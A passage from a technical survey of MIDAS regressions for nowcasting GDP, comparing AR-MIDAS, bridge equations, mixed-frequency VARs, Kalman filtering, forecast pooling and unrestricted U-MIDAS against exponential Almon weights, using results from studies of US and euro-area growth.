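The obvious way to use last quarter's growth is to add it to the regression:

$$y_t = \alpha + \lambda y_{t-1} + \beta\,B(L^{1/3};\theta)\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

But last quarter's growth itself depends on last quarter's indicator, and so on backwards. Substituting repeatedly for the lagged term gives

$$y_t = \frac{\alpha}{1-\lambda} + \beta\,\frac{B(L^{1/3};\theta)}{1-\lambda L}\,x_t + \frac{\varepsilon_t}{1-\lambda L}$$

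where $1/(1-\lambda L)$ stands for $1 + \lambda L + \lambda^2L^2 + \dots$ and $L$ moves a series back by a whole quarter. The pattern of monthly weights therefore repeats every quarter, scaled down by $\lambda$ each time. Duarte (2014), in *Autoregressive augmentation of MIDAS regressions*, illustrates this with monthly weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, a slope of 1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.7:

| Quarter | Third month | Second month | First month |
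|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| One earlier | 0.42 | 0.175 | 0.105 |
| Two earlier | 0.294 | 0.123 | 0.074 |

The weights on successively earlier months fall from 0.60 to 0.15, jump to 0.42, fall to 0.105 and jump again. This pattern looks seasonal even if neither series is. Ghysels, Sinko and Valkanov had noticed the problem and recommended this regression only for seasonal predictors.

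Clements and Galvão (2008), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting With Mixed-Frequency Data*, introduced the autoregressive term in a different way, now usually called AR-MIDAS:

$$y_t = \alpha + \lambda y_{t-1} + \beta\,B(L^{1/3};\theta)(1-\lambda L)\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Solving this for $y_t$ again divides the indicator's polynomial by $1-\lambda L$, but now the two factors cancel, leaving only $\beta B(L^{1/3};\theta)x_t$. In Duarte's example, the regression puts weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 on the current quarter's months and −0.42, −0.175 and −0.105 on the previous quarter's. The negative weights exactly offset the effect of the previous quarter's indicator values that lagged GDP growth would otherwise carry into the current quarter.

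Econometricians call this a common-factor restriction because the factor $1-\lambda L$ applies to both the target and the predictor. It is equivalent to a plain MIDAS regression with autocorrelated errors:

$$y_t = a + \beta\,B(L^{1/3};\theta)\,x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = \lambda u_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Past growth thus affects the nowcast only through the regression's last error. If the indicator implied growth of 0.4% last quarter and actual growth was 0.6%, the error was 0.2 percentage points. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the forecaster adds 0.06 percentage points to this quarter's nowcast.

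The restriction adds only one parameter, but estimation takes more steps. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data*, the working paper behind the article, Clements and Galvão (2006) start with a plain MIDAS regression and regress its residuals on their own lag to get a first value of $\lambda$. They subtract $\lambda$ times the lagged value from both series and use NLS to estimate the weights from the transformed series. They use these estimates as starting values for a search over all parameters together.

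Duarte argues that the restriction is unnecessary because the response to a rise in any one month of the quarter declines smoothly, as the columns of the table show. If the indicator rises in the third month, growth is higher by 0.60 in that quarter, 0.42 in the next and 0.294 in the one after. For a rise in the first month, the figures are 0.15, 0.105 and 0.074. The jumps appear only when the responses for the three months are interleaved by reading across the rows. The common-factor restriction also assumes that the target and the predictor share the same autoregressive dynamics, which need not be true. In Duarte's forecasts of euro-area GDP, no version was clearly the most accurate, and versions without the restriction were sometimes the best.

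### A new regression every month

A MIDAS regression relates GDP growth directly to the available months of an indicator, without forecasting the missing ones. Each forecast horizon therefore has its own regression, with its own slope and weights. This is called direct forecasting. The alternative is iterated forecasting, in which a monthly model predicts one month ahead and the forecaster reapplies it to its own predictions until they reach the target date.

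With a quarterly target and a monthly indicator, the direct regression is

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta\,B(L^{1/3};\theta)\,x_{t-h} + \varepsilon_t$$

If monthly data are available only through the end of the previous quarter, $h$ is 1. It falls to 2/3 when data for the first month of the current quarter arrive, and to 1/3 when data for the second month arrive. The current quarter's monthly data are called leads because they cover a later period than the latest GDP figure.

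The calendar below follows the data for a euro-area nowcast of the fourth quarter of 1999. It uses the publication delays from Kuzin, Marcellino and Schumacher's *MIDAS versus mixed-frequency VAR* (2009). Interest rates for a month are available as soon as the month ends, and industrial production for that month comes out two months later. GDP for a quarter appears by the start of the third month of the next quarter.

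| Date of nowcast | Latest GDP growth | Latest interest rate | Latest industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of September | second quarter, $y_{t-2}$ | September, $x_{t-1}$ | July, $x_{t-5/3}$ |
| End of October | second quarter, $y_{t-2}$ | October, $x_{t-2/3}$ | August, $x_{t-4/3}$ |
| End of November | third quarter, $y_{t-1}$ | November, $x_{t-1/3}$ | September, $x_{t-1}$ |

The uneven ends of the three columns are the ragged edge. MIDAS handles it by choosing a different $h$ for each predictor. At the end of October, the AR-MIDAS regression for industrial production is

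$$y_t = \alpha + \lambda y_{t-2} + \beta\,B(L^{1/3};\theta)(1-\lambda L^2)\,x_{t-4/3} + \varepsilon_t$$

To estimate it, the forecaster treats every past quarter as if it had been nowcast with two months to go. This pairs growth in the second quarter of 1999 with industrial production up to February, growth in the first quarter with production up to November 1998, and so on. The forecaster then applies the estimated coefficients to data up to August 1999. A month later, the forecaster moves the predictor forward by one month for every quarter, replaces $y_{t-2}$ with $y_{t-1}$ and estimates the coefficients again.

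This is easy to automate, but it makes changes in the nowcast harder to explain. The nowcast at the end of November differs from the one at the end of October both because a new figure has arrived and because the weights on all the old figures have changed. Clements and Galvão point out that revisions to the published data can change the weights further.

#### What a bridge equation does instead

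A bridge equation also uses the months available so far, but fills in the missing ones with a monthly model. Suppose that two months are known, and that the monthly model forecasts the third as $\rho$ times the second. With slope $\beta$ on the quarterly average, the indicator contributes

$$\beta\,\frac{x_1 + x_2 + \rho x_2}{3} = \frac{\beta}{3}\,\bigl[x_1 + (1+\rho)x_2\bigr]$$

So the bridge equation is also a weighted sum of published months, with weights that follow from its assumptions. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the second month gets 66% of the weight and the first month 34%. If $\rho$ is −0.3, as it might be for a monthly growth rate that tends to reverse, the second month gets only 41%. A MIDAS regression can reproduce both patterns, but it has to estimate the weights from quarterly observations.

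The bridge equation is better if its assumptions are right, because 25 years of data contain 300 months for estimating $\rho$ but only 100 quarters for estimating MIDAS weights. It does worse if the three months affect GDP unequally or if the monthly model is poor. Similarly, Kuzin and colleagues summarise research on direct and iterated forecasts as showing that the direct method generally seems to do better only when the iterated model is substantially wrong.

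### Clements and Galvão on US growth

Clements and Galvão evaluated their nowcasts using the data as first published, so the nowcasts would not benefit from later revisions. For three monthly indicators, they made 77 forecasts at each horizon, using editions of the data from 1985 to 2005. They compared MIDAS with a quarterly regression on the average of the three months that used data up to the previous quarter. The table gives root mean squared errors for MIDAS without the autoregressive term, measured against the first published GDP figures.

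| Indicator | Quarterly regression | MIDAS, same data | MIDAS, one more month | MIDAS, two more months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.450 | 0.431 | 0.382 | 0.351 |
| Employment | 0.437 | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.427 |
| Capacity utilisation | 0.439 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.435 |

With two months of industrial production from the current quarter, the MSE ratio of MIDAS to the quarterly regression was 0.61. When both used the same data, the ratio was 0.92, so about four-fifths of the fall in root mean squared error came from newer data, which a bridge equation would also have used. The remaining fifth came from weighting the months differently, but even that gain is uncertain, because with fully revised data the same comparison slightly favoured the quarterly regression.

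The January forecasts also look slightly more accurate than they would have been in real time, because they used GDP growth for the fourth quarter, which a forecaster would not have had until the end of the month.

A second experiment used ten leading indicators, such as building permits, share prices and consumer expectations, to forecast growth from 1989 to 2002. At one quarter ahead, with no data from the current quarter, adding the autoregressive term improved the MIDAS forecasts for nine of the ten, but only building permits then forecast better than a regression of GDP growth on its own past. Some of the others still contained useful information, since combining their forecasts with those of that regression would have helped. Clements and Galvão (2009) were more positive in *Forecasting US output growth using leading indicators*, finding that leading indicators had significant predictive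 ability at horizons up to a year and that monthly data on the current quarter improved it further.

### A monthly model of everything

Kuzin, Marcellino and Schumacher (2011), in *MIDAS vs. mixed-frequency VAR*, compared MIDAS with a model that describes the predictor as well as the target. A vector autoregression (VAR) explains each of several series by the past values of all of them. In the mixed-frequency version, the series are a monthly indicator and monthly GDP growth, $y^*$, which nobody observes. Published quarterly growth is tied to it by

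$$y_t = \tfrac13 y^*_t + \tfrac23 y^*_{t-1/3} + y^*_{t-2/3} + \tfrac23 y^*_{t-1} + \tfrac13 y^*_{t-4/3}$$

Comparing two quarterly averages gives the weights 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. The model fills in the missing monthly GDP figures and the gaps at the ragged edge in the same way, with estimates from the rest of the data.

This makes full use of the monthly data, but the number of coefficients grows quickly as indicators are added. A VAR with GDP, ten indicators and two lags has $11^2 \times 2 = 242$ lag coefficients. A MIDAS regression with the same ten indicators has 31 parameters, three for each indicator and an intercept. An error in one equation of a VAR can also harm the forecasts from the others. For this reason Kuzin and colleagues used only one indicator in each VAR.

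Kuzin and colleagues used about 20 monthly indicators to forecast euro-area growth in the 34 quarters from late 1999 to early 2008. They used final figures but deleted the latest values of each series at every forecast date to reproduce the ragged edge. They made nine forecasts for each quarter, one a month. The next table, from the 2009 version, gives the ratio of the MSE of the single-indicator models to that of a forecast that always equals average past growth. The ratios are averages over the models, and the dates assume a fourth-quarter target.

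| Method | Start of April | Start of July | Start of October | Start of December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDAS | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| AR-MIDAS | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Mixed-frequency VAR | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

AR-MIDAS was clearly the best of the three for nowcasts. Kuzin and colleagues compared it with the VAR for each indicator, and its mean squared error was on average 24% lower in December, 9% lower in October and 27% higher in April. They concluded that the two methods complement each other, with MIDAS suited to short horizons and the VAR to long ones.

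At the longest horizons, however, the typical VAR won mainly by forecasting about as well as past average growth, with an average ratio of 0.99. An iterated forecast returns to the average as the horizon lengthens, whereas a direct regression still has to estimate its coefficients even if the indicator has no predictive power left. With the roughly 45 quarters of data available halfway through the evaluation period, the formula $K/(T-K-1)$ implies that estimating three useless coefficients adds 7% to the error variance and estimating four adds 10%. The formula is for linear regressions, but it explains much of the ratios of 1.09 and 1.14.

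The MIDAS regressions in this comparison went back no more than four months, so the weighting curve had few lags to weight. With so few, each lag could almost have had its own freely estimated coefficient, as in U-MIDAS. The evaluation also ended before output collapsed in late 2008, so it doesn't show how accurate any of the methods would be in a severe recession.

### When one equation is as good as the Kalman filter

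Mixed-frequency VARs belong to the larger class of state-space models, which assume that hidden variables drive the published series. The standard way to estimate the hidden variables is the Kalman filter. Suppose a monthly index of business conditions, $f$, has persistence $\rho$, and the indicator $x$ equals $f$ plus noise. Each month the filter updates its estimate of $f$ by

$$\hat f_t = \rho \hat f_{t-1/3} + \kappa\,(x_t - \rho \hat f_{t-1/3})$$

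The term in brackets is the surprise in the new figure. The share of it that goes into the estimate, $\kappa$, is smaller the noisier the indicator is. After enough months $\kappa$ settles at a constant value, and substituting backwards gives

$$\hat f_t = \kappa \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \bigl[\rho(1-\kappa)\bigr]^j x_{t-j/3}$$

Bai, Ghysels and Wright (2010) point out in *State Space Models and MIDAS Regressions* that these weights are exponential Almon weights with $\theta_2 = 0$ and $\theta_1 = \ln[\rho(1-\kappa)]$. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and the noise has the same variance as the monthly shocks to $f$, then $\kappa$ is 0.60 and each weight is 36% of the one before. If GDP growth depends on $f$, a MIDAS regression with enough lags gives the same forecast as the filter in a large sample, and it doesn't require a model for the indicator.

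Adding past GDP growth complicates the weights, because it provides an extra observation every third month. The weights follow a three-month pattern that repeats at a smaller size every quarter. If GDP is as noisy as the indicator, the pattern in this example is 0.37, 0.13 and 0.05, before scaling for the horizon, and each earlier quarter gets 3% of the weight of the quarter after it. Multiplicative MIDAS reproduces this pattern exactly by using one curve to weight the three months within a quarter and another to weight successive quarters.

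Bai and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy MIDAS loses when it can only approximate the filter, because the noise is persistent or there are two hidden factors. The MIDAS weights and the filter's weights sometimes differed visibly, especially when persistence was extreme, but the mean squared forecast errors were practically equal in every case. This is the same effect as in the 12-lag example, where wrong weights added little to the forecast error.

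All this assumes that the state-space model is correct. When the data came from two factors but the filter allowed for only one, MIDAS usually forecast better, typically with a mean squared error 10% to 20% lower. The comparison favours MIDAS somewhat, since Bai and colleagues fitted its weights to the true two-factor process. These calculations also ignore estimation error, which matters with a hundred quarters of data.

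In actual forecasts of US growth, neither method was consistently better. Bai and colleagues evaluated nine monthly indicators one at a time, most of them from 1979 to early 2009, always with two months of the first target quarter known. MIDAS did better with the term spread (the gap between long and short interest rates) and consumer expectations, and the Kalman filter did better with personal income and manufacturing. The oil price was the best indicator for both methods. With it, the root mean squared error of the nowcast was 0.65 standard deviations of GDP growth for MIDAS and 0.69 for the filter. For the next quarter, the errors were 0.76 and 0.65. However, the oil price data start later than most of the others, so these forecasts covered a shorter and possibly easier period.

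The published version was less favourable to MIDAS than the 2010 draft. In *State Space Models and MIDAS Regressions*, Bai, Ghysels and Wright (2013) concluded that the two methods produce similar forecasts, but that the Kalman filter is "a bit more accurate" in most cases and requires much more computation. A forecaster who wants only the GDP figure therefore loses little accuracy by using a single MIDAS equation. A state-space model also forecasts the monthly indicators, which can be useful in themselves.

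### Averaging many nowcasts

Forecasters have dozens of indicators, and putting them all into one regression is costly even with three parameters each. They can instead run a separate regression for each indicator and average the nowcasts, which is called pooling. If $N$ nowcasts have errors with the same variance $s^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the average has an error variance of

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

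Pooling 20 nowcasts with a correlation of 0.7 removes 28% of the variance. Adding more nowcasts could not raise this above 30%, because their shared errors do not average out.

Clements and Galvão compared pooling with a single large regression for their ten leading indicators. These are root mean squared errors for forecasts made from 1989 to 2002:

| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
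|---|---|---|
| All ten indicators, MIDAS | 0.478 | 0.630 |
| Selected indicators and lags, quarterly regression | 0.594 | 0.685 |
| Average of ten MIDAS forecasts | 0.420 | 0.475 |
| Average of ten quarterly forecasts | 0.418 | 0.479 |

MIDAS was clearly better at holding many indicators in one equation, but pooling beat it at both horizons. Once the forecasts were pooled, the choice between monthly and quarterly data made no practical difference. (None of these forecasts used months from the current quarter, which is where MIDAS had its largest advantage.)

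Pooling also narrowed the differences between methods in the euro area. For nowcasts made in December, the MSE ratio against past average growth averaged 0.62 across the single AR-MIDAS models and 0.82 across the single VARs. Averaging the nowcasts from all the models of each kind with equal weights lowered the ratios to 0.54 and 0.60. If there were exactly 20 models of each kind, these figures imply an average correlation between errors of about 0.86 for AR-MIDAS and 0.72 for the VARs. The AR-MIDAS nowcasts probably resemble one another because they all use the same lagged GDP growth, so averaging them reduces the error less.

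A few single indicators still did better than the average. An index of industrial raw material prices had a ratio of 0.47 with AR-MIDAS in December, and 17% of the AR-MIDAS models beat their pool. But a forecaster in 1999 couldn't have known which ones would, and Kuzin and colleagues cite evidence that the best indicators for the euro area change over time. They also tried weighting each model by the inverse of its mean squared error over the previous four quarters. This made no difference to AR-MIDAS nowcasts made in December, but it lowered the ratio for forecasts made the previous August from 0.87 to 0.82.

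### A thousand daily financial series

Financial prices avoid the delays and revisions of monthly indicators. They are available the same day, so the data have almost no ragged edge. At the end of the second month of a quarter, a forecaster already has about 44 trading days of leads. The difficulty is the large number of series and the many lags of each.

Andreou, Ghysels and Kourtellos (2013), in *Should Macroeconomic Forecasters Use Daily Financial Data and How?*, reduced about 1,000 daily financial series to a few daily factors that summarise the movements many of the series share. They then combined forecasts from separate MIDAS regressions, updating them during the quarter as new prices came in. This approach uses weight curves to handle the many lags and pooling to handle the many series. Bai and colleagues cited an earlier version of the study, which used close to a hundred series,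 as a case where estimating a complete state-space model would have been very difficult.

The abstract of an earlier version, also titled *Should macroeconomic forecasters use daily financial data and how?*, reported that all models forecast much worse after the financial crisis, but that daily models worsened less than traditional ones. The gains came mainly from government securities, share prices and, above all, measures of corporate risk. This is plausible because the crisis began in credit markets, but other series might be more useful in a different kind of recession. As with industrial production, part of any gain over a quarterly model may come from newer data rather than from daily weights. Comparing the daily model with one that uses a plain average of the same prices up to the same day would separate these two effects.

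## 2012 to 2015: unrestricted lags compared with exponential Almon weights

Most of these GDP nowcasts used monthly indicators with only a few lags, so the weight curve had few coefficients to restrict. In *U-MIDAS*, Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher (2012) compared the usual exponential Almon weights with unrestricted MIDAS, or U-MIDAS, which gives every lag its own coefficient and estimates them all by OLS. Clements and Galvão, among others, had already run such regressions, but nobody had systematically studied what the curve contributes. The journal version followed in 2015.

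### A monthly model implies free quarterly weights

Suppose that the target follows a monthly model, although statisticians publish it only once a quarter:

$$y_t = \rho\,y_{t-1/3} + \delta\,x_{t-1/3} + e_t$$

The monthly shocks $e_t$ are unpredictable. The forecaster never sees $y_{t-1/3}$, but the same equation expresses it in terms of the month before. Substituting twice gives

$$y_t = \rho^3 y_{t-1} + \delta\bigl(x_{t-1/3} + \rho\,x_{t-2/3} + \rho^2 x_{t-1}\bigr) + e_t + \rho\,e_{t-1/3} + \rho^2 e_{t-2/3}$$

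Apart from the shocks, only published figures remain on the right. Each quarter's error contains different shocks, so the errors are uncorrelated, and OLS can estimate

$$y_t = \mu + \lambda y_{t-1} + \psi_1 x_{t-1/3} + \psi_2 x_{t-2/3} + \psi_3 x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

without knowing $\rho$ or $\delta$. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and $\delta$ is 1, the weights on the three months are 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

Foroni and colleagues show that this works for any number of lags in the monthly model. One can always multiply the monthly autoregression by a polynomial that leaves only lags of whole quarters. In the example,

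$$(1 + \rho L^{1/3} + \rho^2 L^{2/3})(1 - \rho L^{1/3}) = 1 - \rho^3 L$$

One can recover the monthly model from the quarterly coefficients only under strict conditions, because several monthly models can imply the same quarterly one, but nowcasting doesn't require recovering the monthly model.

The example suits a target measured on one date, but GDP adds up three months of activity. *Mixed frequency models with MA components* (Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2018) works out this case. With the same $\rho$ and $\delta$, the weights cover five months and are 1, 1.9, 2.71, 1.71 and 0.81. The errors of neighbouring quarters share some monthly shocks, so they have a correlation of 0.21. The 2012 paper leaves out this correlation, on the view that enough lags will approximate it.

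Exponential Almon weights can match 1, 0.9 and 0.81 exactly, and they come close to the five-month hump. They fit less well if the monthly model has a second lag. Suppose a target measured on one date each quarter depends on its own last two months with coefficients of 0.125 and 0.5, and on the predictor's last two months with the same coefficients. The quarterly regression then has weights of 0.125, 0.516, 0.127, 0.250, 0 and 0.125 on the latest six months. These weights alternately rise and fall, so it would be wrong to restrict them to a smooth curve, even though the monthly model is simple.

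Free weights are also an approximation if the monthly data contain moving-average terms, so that past shocks directly affect the current value. The exact regression may then need infinitely many lags and have correlated errors. *TF-MIDAS* (Bonino-Gayoso and García-Hiernaux, 2019) compares U-MIDAS with a model that allows for both, using simulated data of this kind. When the target was a three-month sum, the other model's MSE was up to 56% lower than U-MIDAS's with at most three lags, and up to 22% lower when U-MIDAS could use 12. With purely autoregressive data, the two forecast about equally well.

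### Simulations with monthly, weekly and daily predictors

Foroni and colleagues generated artificial data from the one-lag model above, measuring the target on one date each quarter and giving the predictor the same persistence $\rho$ as the target. The frequency ratio was 3, 12 or 60, representing monthly, weekly or daily predictors of a quarterly target. For each setting, they generated 500 samples, each with 100 quarters for the first estimation and another 50 to forecast. The forecaster knew all but the last of the predictor's values for the quarter.

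The competing regression was AR-MIDAS with exponential Almon weights, the common-factor restriction and NLS estimation. Its weight curve covered one and a half quarters. U-MIDAS could go back equally far, but the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) chose how many lags to keep. It selects the regression with the smallest value of

$$T\ln(\text{RSS}/T) + p\ln T$$

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and $p$ is the number of coefficients. With 100 quarters, an extra lag has to lower the RSS by about 4.5% to earn its place. The Akaike criterion (AIC) replaces $\ln T$ with 2 and so requires only 2%.

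The table gives the mean out-of-sample MSE ratio of U-MIDAS to MIDAS. Values below one favour U-MIDAS.

| Persistence | Ratio 3, BIC | Ratio 12, BIC | Ratio 60, BIC | Ratio 12, AIC | Ratio 60, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10–1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.93–0.94 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.14–1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.91–0.92 | 1.07–1.09 | 1.22–1.24 | 1.03–1.05 | 1.30–1.32 |

The ranges cover three values of $\delta$, from 0.1 to 1. The strength of the predictor's effect made surprisingly little difference, probably because Foroni and colleagues also rescaled the shocks to keep the target's variance at 1.

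At a persistence of 0.1, almost all the weight belongs to the latest observation. Both methods can reproduce this pattern, so they forecast equally well. Higher persistence spreads the weight over more lags. At a frequency ratio of 3, there are still only three lags, and U-MIDAS, which leaves the weights unrestricted, did better. At a ratio of 60 and a persistence of 0.9, the weight on a day one month back is still a tenth of the latest day's weight, so U-MIDAS needs dozens of coefficients to follow the decline. MIDAS had the smaller error in more than 90% of those samples.

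Persistence here is measured between consecutive observations of the predictor, so the rows of the table do not describe the same economic process sampled at different frequencies. A correlation of 0.9 between consecutive observations falls to 0.73 after a quarter if the data are monthly, and to almost zero if they are daily.

#### Too few lags or too many?

BIC tends to choose few lags, so U-MIDAS might have done worse at ratio 60 because BIC left out useful ones. Foroni and colleagues checked this by switching to AIC. The results at ratio 60 got worse, and they concluded that the main problem was too many coefficients.

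The in-sample fit suggests that BIC was also leaving out signal. With every lag included, unrestricted weights must fit the sample at least as well as a curve, yet at ratio 60 and a persistence of 0.9, the in-sample MSE of U-MIDAS was 13% to 14% higher than that of MIDAS. AIC recovers some of the missing signal but adds estimation error. At ratio 12, this tradeoff was worthwhile, and AIC cut the disadvantage of U-MIDAS from about 8% to 4%. At ratio 60, no number of lags worked well, because using few lags misses too much of a slow decline in the weights and using many adds too much estimation error.

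### When the exponential Almon curve is true

Foroni and colleagues then generated the target from a MIDAS regression with exponential Almon weights. This should favour the restricted method. The predictor had a persistence of 0.9 and $\theta_1$ was 0.7 throughout. These are again mean MSE ratios of U-MIDAS to MIDAS:

| $\theta_2$ | Ratio 3 | Ratio 12 | Ratio 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.025 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
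| −0.05 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| −0.3 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The shape of the weight curve explains the results at ratio 60. When $\theta_2$ is −0.3, the latest four days have 96% of the weight, so U-MIDAS needs only a few coefficients and loses little. When $\theta_2$ is −0.025, the weights peak 14 days back and most of the weight lies between 6 and 22 days back, so U-MIDAS needs more than 20 coefficients on closely correlated lags.

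The results at ratio 3, where MIDAS forecasts were 2% to 10% less accurate than U-MIDAS forecasts, are harder to understand. Foroni and colleagues attribute them to U-MIDAS being more flexible and containing MIDAS as a special case. That explains a better fit within the sample, but flexibility doesn't improve forecasts when the restriction is true. With 100 quarters, each extra coefficient adds roughly 1% of the error variance to the forecast error, so MIDAS should have been slightly more accurate.

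They also mention numerical problems with NLS, which seem a more likely cause. The search started from the best of 12 pairs of shape parameters, but it could still have stopped at a poor solution in some samples. That would be a good practical argument for OLS, but not evidence that the exponential Almon curve is too rigid for monthly data.

#### A window that was too short

The original simulations handicapped MIDAS in another way. The true regression needs only three monthly lags if the lagged target enters freely. The common-factor restriction multiplies the weight curve by $1-\lambda L$, so the curve has to supply the three weights divided by that factor:

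$$\frac{1 + \rho L^{1/3} + \rho^2L^{2/3}}{1-\rho^3L} = \frac{1}{1-\rho L^{1/3}}$$

These weights decline geometrically without end. At ratio 3, the curve covered only five or six months, depending on how the program rounded one and a half quarters. With a persistence of 0.9, those months contain less than half of the total weight. At ratio 60, the window contains nearly all of it. The design thus penalised MIDAS most heavily at ratio 3 and high persistence, where U-MIDAS did best. The short window can't be the whole explanation, because at a persistence of 0.5 it contains at least 97% of the weight and MIDAS was still about 6% behind.

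Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanović later ran a comparison without the common-factor restriction, again using monthly data and 100 quarters, but with 12 lags in MIDAS. U-MIDAS no longer had an advantage at high persistence. For three-month sums generated by the one-lag model, the mean MSE ratio of U-MIDAS to MIDAS was 1.00 at a persistence of 0.94, 1.03 at 0.9 and 1.01 at 0.5.

At a persistence of 0.1, however, the ratio was 0.83. The true weights are then nearly equal for three months and drop almost to zero in the fourth, which an exponential Almon curve over 12 months can only approximate. Errors in the weights also matter more because the months are only weakly correlated. A MIDAS regression with three lags and a moving-average error did about as well as U-MIDAS, so the problem seems to have been the 12-month window.

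The same study included the two-lag model with the jagged weights of 0.125, 0.516, 0.127 and so on, for which the MSE of U-MIDAS was 6% lower than that of MIDAS. This supports the original argument better than the 2012 simulations do, because the true weights don't follow a smooth curve. At ratio 3, the choice therefore seems to depend on the shape of the weights and the length of the window, not just on persistence.

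### Nowcasts of US growth

Foroni and colleagues next tried both methods on US GDP, using the ten components of the Conference Board's leading index one at a time, with up to six monthly lags. The data began in 1959, and the nowcasts covered 1985 to early 2011. The study used final data but reproduced the publication delays. The table gives MSEs relative to that of a regression of GDP growth on its own past values, for nowcasts made at the start of a quarter's third month.

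| Indicator | MIDAS, to 2006 | U-MIDAS, to 2006 | MIDAS, to 2011 | U-MIDAS, to 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real money supply | 1.42 | 1.16 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| Share prices | 1.13 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Weekly hours in manufacturing | 1.28 | 1.53 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| Orders for capital goods | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| Orders for consumer goods | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Building permits | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
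| New unemployment claims | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Supplier deliveries | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Term spread | 1.57 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| Consumer expectations | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The choice of indicator affected accuracy far more than the choice of weights. Using U-MIDAS instead of MIDAS reduced the error of nowcasts based on the money supply by a fifth, but nowcasts that ignored the money supply were still more accurate. Foroni and colleagues therefore count only the cases in which at least one of the methods improved on the benchmark. Before the financial crisis, U-MIDAS was more accurate in five of these cases and MIDAS in three, across all three nowcast dates in the quarter. With the crisis included, U-MIDAS was more accurate in nine and MIDAS in eight.

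Some indicators consistently worked better with one method. Unemployment claims worked better with free weights on every date and in both periods. Orders for consumer goods worked better with the exponential Almon curve on every date once the sample included the crisis. But most of these differences were only a few per cent, which is weak evidence from a sample of only 105 quarters.

Hours worked in manufacturing show how misleading in-sample fit can be. With free weights, the in-sample MSE for 1959 to 2006 was 27% lower than with the exponential Almon curve, but the MSE of the nowcasts from 1985 to 2006 was 20% higher. Overfitting alone would not produce a 27% in-sample gain with six lags and 192 quarters. More plausibly, the relationship between hours and growth changed over time, and the free weights had captured the old relationship more closely.

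### Nowcasts of euro-area growth

The euro-area data were a harder test for unrestricted weights because GDP figures began only in 1996. The first nowcast, for early 2003, therefore used fewer than 30 quarters. If the regression included six monthly lags and lagged growth, the formula $K/(T-K-1)$ implies that estimation error would add about 35% to the error variance, compared with 17% for the four parameters of MIDAS. Using BIC to drop some lags would reduce the gap.

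Foroni and colleagues used about 140 monthly indicators, again one at a time. The next table gives the distribution, across indicators, of the U-MIDAS MSE divided by the MIDAS MSE for nowcasts made one month before the quarter ends.

| | In-sample, to 2006 | Nowcasts, 2003–2006 | In-sample, to 2010 | Nowcasts, 2003–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
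| 75th percentile | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 1.17 |

Before the crisis, the typical indicator forecast equally well with either method. With the crisis included, U-MIDAS was better for fewer than a quarter of the indicators at this horizon. Foroni and colleagues attribute this to the sharp fall and recovery of GDP around the turn of 2009, which strongly affected U-MIDAS's unrestricted coefficients. For nowcasts made one or two months earlier, the median ratios were closer to one, at 1.06 and 1.01.

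Unrestricted lags (U-MIDAS) did very well with some business surveys. For nowcasts made two months before the end of the quarter, the Business Climate Indicator had an MSE ratio against the autoregressive benchmark of 0.29 with U-MIDAS and 0.57 with MIDAS. For nowcasts made a month later, the ratios were nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.48. With production expectations, MIDAS had the lower ratio one month before the end of the quarter (0.44 against 0.52), and U-MIDAS had the lower ratio two months before (0.28 against 0.33). These results were among the ten best from about 280 combinations of indicator and method, and were selected after the results were known, so some of their success was probably luck.

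Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher (2011) recommended choosing between the methods case by case in *U-MIDAS*, the first version of their study. They were more confident in the abstract of the published article, *Unrestricted mixed data sampling (MIDAS)* (2015), where they wrote that applications to GDP confirm the good performance of U-MIDAS at small frequency ratios. The working-paper results fit the earlier advice better, because they show that unrestricted weights are a serious alternative for monthly indicators but not that they usually forecast better.

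### Almon's own polynomial was not in the test

Later researchers have applied the finding to Almon lags in general. *High-frequency Density Nowcasts of U.S. State-Level Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (2025) cites the 2015 article when choosing weights for an annual target. It uses a cubic Almon polynomial for the weekly indicator's weights, with two end-point restrictions that reduce it to two parameters, and leaves the weights on monthly and quarterly indicators unrestricted. But the 2012 simulations tested only the exponential Almon lag, which did better than unrestricted weights at a frequency ratio of 12, the ratio between monthly data and an annual target.

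Those simulations also did not isolate the effect of the weight curve, because the two methods differed in how they treated the lagged target, how they chose the number of lags and whether they needed a numerical search. Almon's polynomial would allow a cleaner comparison, since both regressions could then use OLS with the same lags and the same lagged target.

With three monthly lags, a quadratic Almon lag and U-MIDAS are the same regression. For the five-month weights of 1, 1.9, 2.71, 1.71 and 0.81, a quadratic misses about 0.02% of the signal's variance if the predictor has a persistence of 0.9. It has two fewer coefficients to estimate than U-MIDAS, which reduces the error variance by about 2% with 100 quarters of data. With 60 daily lags, it would have 57 fewer coefficients to estimate.

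## From 2015: restricted lag weights estimated by least squares

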